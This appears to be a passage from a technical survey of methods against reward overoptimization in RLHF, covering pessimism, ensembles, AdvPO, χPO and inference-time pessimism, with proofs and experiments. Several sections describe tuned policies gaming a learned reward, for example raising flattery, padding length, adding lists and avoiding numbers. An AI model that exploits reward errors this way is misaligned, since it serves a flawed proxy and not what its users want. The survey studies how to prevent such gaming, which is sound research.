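D is the best response. Nobody has compared it with anything, but A and B differ in the same feature that separates D from C, so D's reward can still be estimated from the data. The estimate of the first weight is unreliable because it depends on the single comparison of B with C, which B has a 27% chance of winning. If B wins and $n$ is large, the estimated first weight is positive, A or B gets the highest estimated reward, and the policy earns at least 1.0 less reward than D. Further comparisons of A with B do not correct this mistake. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss of the plain method is at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

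The pessimistic method avoids this because the margins of A and B never shrink. With $v=0$, C has no margin and D's shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so with high probability the method picks C or D, and its loss falls toward zero at the same rate. Even if A and B have appeared in thousands of comparisons, their rewards remain uncertain because nearly all of those comparisons were between the two of them. A developer who can collect more votes should use $\Sigma$ to find the pair whose feature difference the data cover least, here B and C, and collect another vote on that pair.

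Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can beat the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor. But the constants in $f$ grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards, so a developer would have to tune the margin instead of taking it from the theorem. Real reward models also learn their features during training, and finding the worst case over a set of neural networks is generally impractical. They suggest that the usual KL penalty may serve as a rough substitute.

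### An adversarial reward that becomes a supervised loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a way to apply pessimism without constructing a confidence set. They imagine an adversary who chooses the reward function after seeing the policy:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

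Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y_0$ comes from a baseline policy, and $\mathcal L(r)$ is the usual loss for fitting rewards to comparisons. The adversary lowers the scores of the policy's responses but incurs a penalty for contradicting the comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two. $\mathcal L$ rises a good deal when the adversary lowers the score of a response like those in many comparisons, but hardly at all when the response is unfamiliar.

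Three steps turn this into a practical loss. First, exchange the max and the min. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the familiar $\pi^*$, and its regularized value is the average of $\beta\log Z(x)$. Next, insert this value, which leaves a minimization over $r$ alone:

$$\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y_0)\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

Finally, write the reward in terms of its policy, as DPO does. The terms in $Z$ cancel, and what remains of the bracket is $-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)$ plus a constant. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses in the dataset, the result is

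$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{RPO}}(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big].$$

The extra term is the standard supervised loss for imitating the preferred responses. Liu and colleagues call the method RPO, for regularized preference optimization.

In the earlier three-response example, a policy could minimize the DPO loss while giving 98% of its probability to the response nobody had judged. With the supervised term added, the only policy that minimizes the loss gives 50% to each of the two judged responses.

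The max and min can be swapped if the set of candidate rewards is convex or close to it, and Huang and colleagues found that the method can fail without this condition. When the condition holds, the policy's shortfall relative to any policy that the data cover well shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The guarantee still applies when the mix of prompts changes, but the bound grows in proportion to the largest factor by which any prompt has become more common, so it gives no guarantee for kinds of prompts that were absent from the training data.

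The experimental support is modest. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare 150 pairs of responses for each. GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 pairs the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the win rate adjusted for response length rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. RPO also kept the preferred responses more probable during training than DPO did, but its extra term directly trains for this. The main experiments did not track a gold reward, so they don't show directly how much overoptimization the method prevented.

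### Turning several scores into one

An *ensemble* offers a more direct way to estimate uncertainty for a neural network. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the members' scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$:

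- the mean, $\mu$
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\mu-\lambda\sigma^2$, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization.

The mean is not conservative, because one member with a large overestimate can pull it up. The minimum can be unreliable because comparisons fix each member's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. A member whose scores for a prompt are all shifted down by 3 points could supply the minimum for every response to that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

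Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. Let $p$ be the distribution of possible rewards for a response, which for an ensemble gives each member's score equal weight. Their KL-penalized worst case, in which an adversary replaces $p$ with a distribution $q$, has an exact solution:

$$\tilde r=\min_q\big\{\mathbb E_q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

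The algebra is the same as for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary reweights $p$ by $e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts weight to the low scores. A larger $\beta$ penalizes changes to $p$ more heavily, so $\tilde r$ approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. Between these limits, expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$ gives $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ plus higher-order terms. These terms vanish if $p$ is normal, which makes the variance rule exact with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

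Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten members score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance rule | Adversary's weight on the two low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 83% |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 | over 99.9% |

At $\beta=1$ the variance rule is not cautious enough, because it does not account for the dissenting scores all being on the low side. At $\beta=0.25$ it is too cautious and gives a result below every member's score. The rule treats the scores as normally distributed, which implies a tail below −1, although no member scored that low. The exact formula always stays between the lowest score and the mean.

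Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and the higher-order terms are even harder to estimate. The exact formula seems better for scores that fall into separate clumps, as in the table.

Uncertainty alone doesn't require pessimism. The same paper shows that a Bayesian treatment, which assumes no adversary, gives $+\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. This value is never below the mean, and in the example it is 1.79 at $\beta=1$. Pessimism is justified because optimization selects for overestimates, much as an adversary would.

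### What ensembles achieved in experiments

Coste and colleagues reused Gao and colleagues' gold-reward setup with open models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different seeds. In some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

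In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy, and by as much as about 75% when some labels were flipped. The minimum and variance rules did not lead to overoptimization in either case, but the mean rule did when labels were flipped. In PPO training, the two conservative rules only reduced overoptimization, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. With a single proxy, eliminating overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2 and resulted in a clearly worse policy.

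They also measured how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized their mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since maximizing the mean let the policy move toward responses on which the members disagreed, and the variance rule largely prevented this.

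These runs also cast doubt on Hahami and colleagues' suggestion to use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty for simplicity. A KL coefficient of 0.01 would then imply $\lambda=50$, whereas Coste and colleagues used $\lambda=0.5$ for best-of-N and $\lambda=0.1$ in the PPO run just described. Hahami and colleagues allow the two coefficients to differ, and in practice the coefficients probably should.

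Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained T5, a language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and factually consistent news summaries. They then compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the preference data.

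On Reddit summaries, best-of-N with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the untuned policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging rewards across models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging across different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, strong optimization against a single reward model or a fine-tuning ensemble often lowered the policy's score under a larger reward model. With pretraining ensembles, this happened only at the smallest reward model size. The decline was greater when PaLM 2 was the evaluator, so an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the original reward models can miss some of the damage.

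The rule for combining scores mattered less than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The mean was usually the best or close to it, the minimum did worse, and conservative rules did slightly better only for smaller models on Reddit summaries. Much of an ensemble's benefit may therefore come from averaging out individual errors, and pessimism may add something when the reward models are weak or the labels noisy. The minimum also discards every score but one. Later methods use more of the information. For example, Fisch and colleagues distill a family of reward models into the policy, and other methods minimize regret instead of maximizing the worst value.

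### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Five reward models take up a lot of memory, which could instead hold one larger model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the memory needed by giving one reward model of 1.3 billion parameters three output heads. In PPO runs scored by a gold model of 6.7 billion parameters, three heads led to less overoptimization than one.

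Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do without an ensemble altogether. Their method, AdvPO, takes the features $\phi$ from the last layer of a trained reward model and builds an ellipsoid around its final weights, much as Zhu and colleagues do. With $g$ the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a set of reference responses, the penalty is

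$$b\sqrt{g^{\top}M^{-1}g},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{y\in\text{data}}\phi(x,y)\,\phi(x,y)^{\top},$$

where $b$ sets the size of the ellipsoid.

This penalty is less severe than penalizing each response separately because it depends on the average over the policy's responses. Suppose half the responses differ from the reference by a vector $u$ and the other half by $-u$. Any set of weights that makes the first half's scores too high makes the second half's too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel and $g$ is zero. A separate penalty for each response would lower the scores of both halves.

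AdvPO's matrix $M$ looks questionable because it sums the features of individual responses, whereas $\Sigma$ sums differences within pairs. In the four-response example, $M$ would count the many comparisons of A with B as information about the level of both rewards, so B's reward would appear better known than D's, when the opposite is true. Real datasets contain more varied pairs, which probably makes the problem smaller.

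In tests with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, AdvPO's uncertainty estimate rose with the gap between proxy and gold rewards. It tracked this gap better than an ensemble of three smaller models, especially on Reddit summaries. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labelers compare the responses. The table gives AdvPO's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

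| Opponent | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11 | 57 |
| PPO with reference responses | 10 | 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 6 | 57 |
| Three-model ensemble, penalty per response | 12.5 | 57 |

AdvPO's lead of 57 points over PPO on summaries overstates what pessimism achieved. AdvPO beat its own version without reference responses by just as much, so most of that lead seems to come from the references, which were of high quality for this task. PPO with the same references is the fairer comparison, and AdvPO led it by 16 points on summaries and 10 on dialogue.

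A *Bayesian reward head* also needs only one large network. It replaces the final layer's fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights, so each response gets a mean reward and a variance. Hahami and colleagues favor this approach because the distribution is normal by construction, which makes the variance rule exact. The approach needs one pass through the network plus a matrix–vector product. The same survey lists a method by Dorka (2024) that learns the whole distribution of rewards, including any separate peaks, and optimizes its lower quantiles.

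The reward model itself can also be made pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues cite work by a different Xu and colleagues (2025) that fine-tunes the reward model this way, so that the policy needs no separate estimate of uncertainty. Such a model could resemble the reward found by the inner minimization in Liu and colleagues' adversarial objective. That reward fits the comparisons but otherwise scores the policy's responses as low as possible.

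### When every reward model makes the same mistake

The reward models in an ensemble learn from the same comparisons and usually start from the same pretrained model, so they may all be wrong in the same way. In that case, their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors even in ensembles with different pretraining seeds. After reinforcement learning on the dialogue task, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, although lists appeared in only about 8% of the training responses and were equally common in preferred and rejected ones. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the posts. Raters had slightly favored longer summaries, and optimization exaggerated that preference. Policies trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave them fewer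 chances to make errors. The ensemble members all rewarded these habits, so penalizing their disagreement could not have prevented them.

Ensemble members can agree closely and still be wrong if they share an error. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with variance $\tau^2$ and an individual part with variance $\omega^2$. The mean of $K$ members then has an error variance of $\tau^2+\omega^2/K$, but the variance among the members reflects only $\omega^2$. With $\tau=1$, $\omega=0.5$ and five members, the error variance of the mean is 1.05, while the variance among the members is 0.25. Adding members cannot reduce the error variance below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the tuned policy converges to the one that is optimal for the biased average reward.

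Reward models pretrained with different seeds share fewer errors than models from the same pretraining run. When Eisenstein and colleagues selected responses with one reward model, models from the same run also scored those responses too high, while models from other runs scored them much lower. For summaries and dialogue, two models from different runs ranked different responses best out of 16 more than half the time. But pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and these models all had the same architecture and were trained on the same text corpus and on judgments from the same raters. Varying those too would presumably reduce the shared errors further, though this experiment did not test that.

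Better calibration can also help, by making a reward model's stated uncertainty match how often it is wrong. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same vote. They suggest keeping the annotators' confidence and fitting it with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. However, a reward model can be well calibrated on held-out comparisons and still be overconfident about the responses that optimization finds. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, yet they diverged on the responses selected by best-of-N. A developer needs new labels on the tuned policy's own responses to check calibration there.

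Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty measures that grow with distance from the training data, even where all the ensemble members agree. AdvPO's ellipsoid partly does this. But if 8% of the answers in the data contain a list, a single answer with a list is not far from that data, so a test of individual responses might not flag it. AdvPO compares averages, so it is more likely to detect that half the answers now contain lists. It still treats the features as correct and only the final weights as uncertain. If the features cannot distinguish a thorough answer from a merely long one, more data will shrink the ellipsoid around the wrong reward.

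None of these methods protects against preference shift. As the original raters cast more votes, disagreement among the reward models shrinks and so does the penalty, whether or not users share those raters' preferences.

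## Conservatism through chi-squared regularization

Confidence sets and ensembles need a separate estimate of how uncertain each reward is. But when the compared responses come from the reference policy, its probabilities already contain much of that information, because data are scarcest for the responses it rarely produces. Penalizing distance from the reference policy can then also penalize uncertainty. A chi-squared penalty does this much better than the usual KL penalty, which Zhu and colleagues suggested might do it roughly.

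### Why distance can measure uncertainty

Let $\Delta=|\hat r-r|$ be the size of the reward error on a response, and let $\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta^2]$ be the average squared error on the reference policy's responses. Fitting the reward to enough comparisons makes $\varepsilon$ small. After tuning, though, the error that counts is the average under the new policy $\pi$. Rewriting that as an average under the reference policy gives

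$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\Delta]=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\Delta\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\Delta^2]}=\sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under $\pi$. Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so Huang and colleagues use the same argument to bound the error in the reward difference between a response from $\pi$ and one from the reference policy.

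For a policy that always gives the same response $y$, the coefficient is $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons, the bound is about one over the square root of the number of times $y$ came up. A lower confidence bound would use a margin of about the same width.

The bound can be nearly exact. In the cover-letter example, suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and all the error is on flattering replies. If tuning raises flattery from 10% to 50%, the average error becomes 0.32, and the bound is 0.33. If tuning raises it from 1% to 50%, the average error is 1.00 and the bound is 1.01. The bound is tightest when the policy favors exactly the responses with the largest errors, as it tends to after optimization against a learned reward.

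Chi-squared tracks the coefficient exactly, because $C(\pi)=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. KL does not. Compare two policies:

- One always gives a response that the reference policy produces 35% of the time. Its KL is 1.05 and its coverage coefficient is 2.9.
- The other behaves like the reference policy 90% of the time, and otherwise gives a response that the reference policy produces once in a million. Its KL is 1.06 and its coverage coefficient is about 10,000.

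A reward model could overrate the one-in-a-million response by 10 points and still have a root-mean-square error of only 0.01 on the reference policy's responses. This error would inflate the second policy's average estimated reward by one point, yet a KL penalty would be about the same for both policies.

### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies an extreme case of this weakness, in which errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. The paper proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL. When the true reward is not heavy-tailed, these policies have no higher true reward than the reference policy.

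For any high threshold $t$, a policy can produce responses with errors above $t$ a fraction $1/t$ of the time. These responses contribute at least one point to the average learned reward, however large $t$ is. In an illustrative case, the reference policy produces errors above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$.

| Threshold $t$ | Gain in learned reward | KL | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 | about 1,000 |
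| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 | about 1,000,000 |

As the threshold rises, KL goes to zero but the coverage coefficient goes to infinity, so a chi-squared penalty would rule these policies out. More generally, Cauchy–Schwarz limits the gain in learned reward to $\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}$ standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. This protection requires a finite standard deviation. If the tail probability fell only as $1/t^{1.5}$, the standard deviation would be infinite, and a chi-squared penalty would not rule out the same construction.

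It isn't clear that real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards and found none that would make the construction work. Even where the bad policies exist, training may not find them.

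Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because real errors are not independent of quality. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the cause of the overoptimization seen so far, but they are a reason not to rely on the KL penalty in the future.

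### From DPO to χPO

Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared penalty into a training method called χPO. It maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

but, like DPO, it does so without a separate reward model. Write $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Under a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy satisfies $\hat r=\beta\log z$ plus a constant for each prompt, which is the formula behind DPO. Under the mixed penalty, it satisfies

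$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi(z)+\text{constant},\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as before. The χPO loss is therefore the DPO loss with $z+\log z$ in place of $\log z$:

$$\mathcal L_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\right)-\beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

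The full method also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to twice the range of possible rewards. The pessimism comes from the linear term. *SquareχPO* (2025), which extends the method to corrupted and privatized labels, gives the same explanation.

The DPO shortcut needs the KL term because, with chi-squared alone, the optimal policy gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. Every sufficiently low reward produces that same zero, so one cannot recover the reward from the policy. The KL term adds a logarithm that goes to minus infinity as $z$ goes to zero, so every finite reward corresponds to a positive probability. Any positive weight on the KL term is enough, and Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee when that weight is any fraction of the chi-squared weight.

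The linear term limits how far the policy can raise any response's probability. Suppose the rewards span a range $R$. Some response must have a ratio $z$ of at most 1, and $\phi$ can differ between two responses by at most $R/\beta$, so no ratio can exceed $1+R/\beta$. Under a KL penalty, the limit is $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, χPO can multiply a response's probability by at most 11, while a KL-regularized policy can multiply it by up to about 22,000.

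### The guarantee, term by term

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $\hat\pi$ the policy that χPO produces. With high probability, and for every comparison policy $\pi^*$ at once, Huang and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\underbrace{\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{error on }\pi^*}+\underbrace{\beta\,C(\pi^*)}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon^2/\beta}_{\text{overoptimization}},\qquad \varepsilon^2\approx\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

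The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to constant factors". $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $V$ is an upper limit on the differences between the rewards that those policies imply.

The three terms come from one comparison. χPO's policy scores at least as high as $\pi^*$ on the penalized objective, so it can be truly worse only if the objective undervalues $\pi^*$ or overvalues $\hat\pi$. The objective can undervalue $\pi^*$ because its reward estimate is too low, which gives the error term, or because of the penalty, which gives the bias. It can overvalue $\hat\pi$ by at most the reward error minus the penalty, which is about

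$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,C(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\hat\pi$ because the penalty grows faster than the possible error as the policy moves away from the reference policy. This step fails with a KL penalty because $C(\hat\pi)$ can be very large even when the KL divergence is small.

With the best choice of $\beta$, the bound becomes a multiple of $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon^2}$. The amount of data needed to match a policy is then proportional to that policy's own coverage coefficient, a property theorists call *single-policy concentrability*. In the cover-letter example, the policy that raises flattery from 1% to 50% would need about nine times as many comparisons as the one that raises it from 10% to 50%. Without pessimism, the amount depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

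The theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the responses in the comparisons come from the reference policy. It also assumes that the model being trained can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty, and that $V$ is finite, which clipping can enforce. The factor $e^{2R}$ in the bound comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which nearly everyone picks a much better response, so the votes are weak evidence of how much better it is. With $R=5$, this factor alone is about 22,000, so the bound shows what the shortfall depends on but can't be used to predict its size.

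### Four responses and two candidate rewards

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four responses. Only two reward functions are possible, and they differ in which of two rare responses is excellent and which is worthless. With $n=100$ comparisons, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. The table gives the resulting policies in that case, with $\beta=0.1$.

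| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Estimated reward | KL penalty | Mixed chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.1% | 93.4% |
| Good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 59.6% | 2.9% |
| Filler | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 3.7% |

Both policies use the same wrong reward. The KL-regularized policy earns a true reward of 0.20, which is less than the reference policy's 0.26. The mixed chi-squared policy earns 0.47, close to the 0.50 earned by always giving the baseline response. No method could reliably find the good response from these data, but a method can still match the baseline, whose coverage coefficient is only 2.

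DPO also makes the baseline response less likely than it was before tuning, even though that response has a higher reward than the filler it is compared with in the data. Lambert described the same side effect.

If maximum likelihood had returned the correct reward, the mixed policy would have done worse than the KL-regularized one, scoring 0.50 instead of 0.80. With ties broken by a fair coin, the KL-regularized policy would average 0.50 and the mixed policy 0.48. In this example, chi-squared regularization narrows the range of outcomes without raising their average.

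Increasing $\beta$ to 0.2 would help the KL-regularized policy here, since it would then give the bad response a probability of only 10%. To rule out this fix, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the baseline response is only slightly better than the rest, so that a large $\beta$ leaves the policy too close to the reference policy to benefit. With a small $\beta$, the shortfall on the first prompt does not shrink with more data, while with a large $\beta$, the total shortfall shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, so halving it means going from 100 comparisons to 10,000. For χPO, the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so 400 comparisons would be enough.

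Adding a supervised loss to DPO, as Liu and colleagues do in RPO, doesn't fix the problem. The model in this example can represent only two policies, one for each candidate reward. The baseline response has the same probability under both policies, and so does the filler. Since the dataset contains only these two responses, both policies have the same supervised loss and the same DPO loss. The method may therefore pick the wrong policy, whatever weight the supervised loss has.

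The example lacks the convexity that Liu and colleagues assume. If the average of the two rewards were also a candidate, it would score both rare responses at 0.5, and the resulting policy would give the baseline response a probability of about 97%. The supervised loss would favor that policy. A large neural network can represent many more than two rewards, so it may often be able to represent something like this average. The example disproves the guarantee for general models, but it doesn't show that RPO usually fails in practice.

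A KL-regularized method can still have a good guarantee. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that such a method needs only single-policy coverage if it also uses pessimistic reward estimates. It also proves that neither pessimistic estimates nor single-policy coverage is necessary for a class of stronger penalties that excludes KL. Both results are about performance on the regularized objective, which includes the penalty, so they don't contradict the example, which measures true reward alone.

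### Tests on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They tuned Pythia-1b, a model with about 1 billion parameters that had already learned to summarize from examples. GPT-4o then judged the tuned models' summaries against a baseline. The table shows win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
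| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO was far less sensitive to a weak penalty or long training. Its best result was not clearly better than DPO's, however, since 56.5% and 55.8% are well within the noise. The comparison at equal $\beta$ also favors χPO, because its objective contains DPO's KL penalty and adds a chi-squared penalty on top. The χPO policies did stay much closer to the reference policy in KL. A more telling test would tune $\beta$ separately for each method at each training length.

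χPO didn't eliminate the decline either. At $\beta=0.05$, its win rate fell by more than 8 points between the second and fourth epochs. The theorem describes the policy that minimizes the loss, and says nothing about what happens along the way when a network passes over the same data repeatedly.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) later tested the assumption about where the data come from by comparing χPO, DPO and a new method, PEPO, on a problem with three responses. When the reference policy generated the comparisons, both χPO and PEPO beat DPO. When a different policy generated them, χPO and DPO failed, but PEPO still worked. χPO's penalty treated the reward estimate for a poor response as reliable because the reference policy produced that response often, although it was not common in the data. It also penalized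 the best response as uncertain, even though its high reward estimate was right.

Many developers are in this second situation because they train on public datasets whose responses came from other models. The ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ then measures distance from a distribution that did not generate the data. A developer can reduce this mismatch by first fine-tuning the reference policy on the dataset's responses.

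### Choosing among samples without training

The same idea suggests an alternative to best-of-N sampling. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) take the reward model as given, with root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses to a prompt. They prove that every selection method falls short of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C(\pi^*)\,\varepsilon^2}$ in some cases. The change-of-measure bound on the damage is therefore close to the best guarantee any method can achieve.

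Best-of-N does not generally reach this limit. The bound on its shortfall has one term that falls as $C(\pi^*)/N$, because more samples are more likely to include a good response, and another that grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. Even with the best N, the shortfall can scale as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Reducing the reward model's error eightfold then reduces the shortfall only fourfold, while the limit would fall eightfold.

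Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples approximately from the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty alone:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Probabilities of zero are not a problem here because no reward has to be recovered from this policy, so the objective doesn't need the KL term. The algorithm draws N responses and finds the threshold $\lambda$ at which their weights, the second factor above, average one. It then goes through the responses in turn and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

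Suppose the algorithm draws four responses with learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and $\beta=0.2$. The threshold is then 0.5 and the weights are 2.5, 1.5, 0 and 0. If the second step reuses these four draws, the algorithm should return the top response about five times in eight and the runner-up about three times in eight, while best-of-four would always return the top one. With thousands of draws, a single badly overrated response receives only a small share of the weight, but best-of-N is certain to pick it.

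The guarantee for this method matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor if $\beta$ is well chosen, and it does not get worse as N grows. Chi-squared regularization also caps the probability ratio at about $R/\beta$, so the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to $R/\beta$, whereas rejection sampling from a KL-regularized policy can need a number that grows exponentially in $R/\beta$.

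Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and science questions with known answers, using 8,192 samples per question. With Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N did slightly better on the same task. Across three tasks and four reward models, the pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences were within the noise. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method because $\beta$ was tuned while N stayed fixed.

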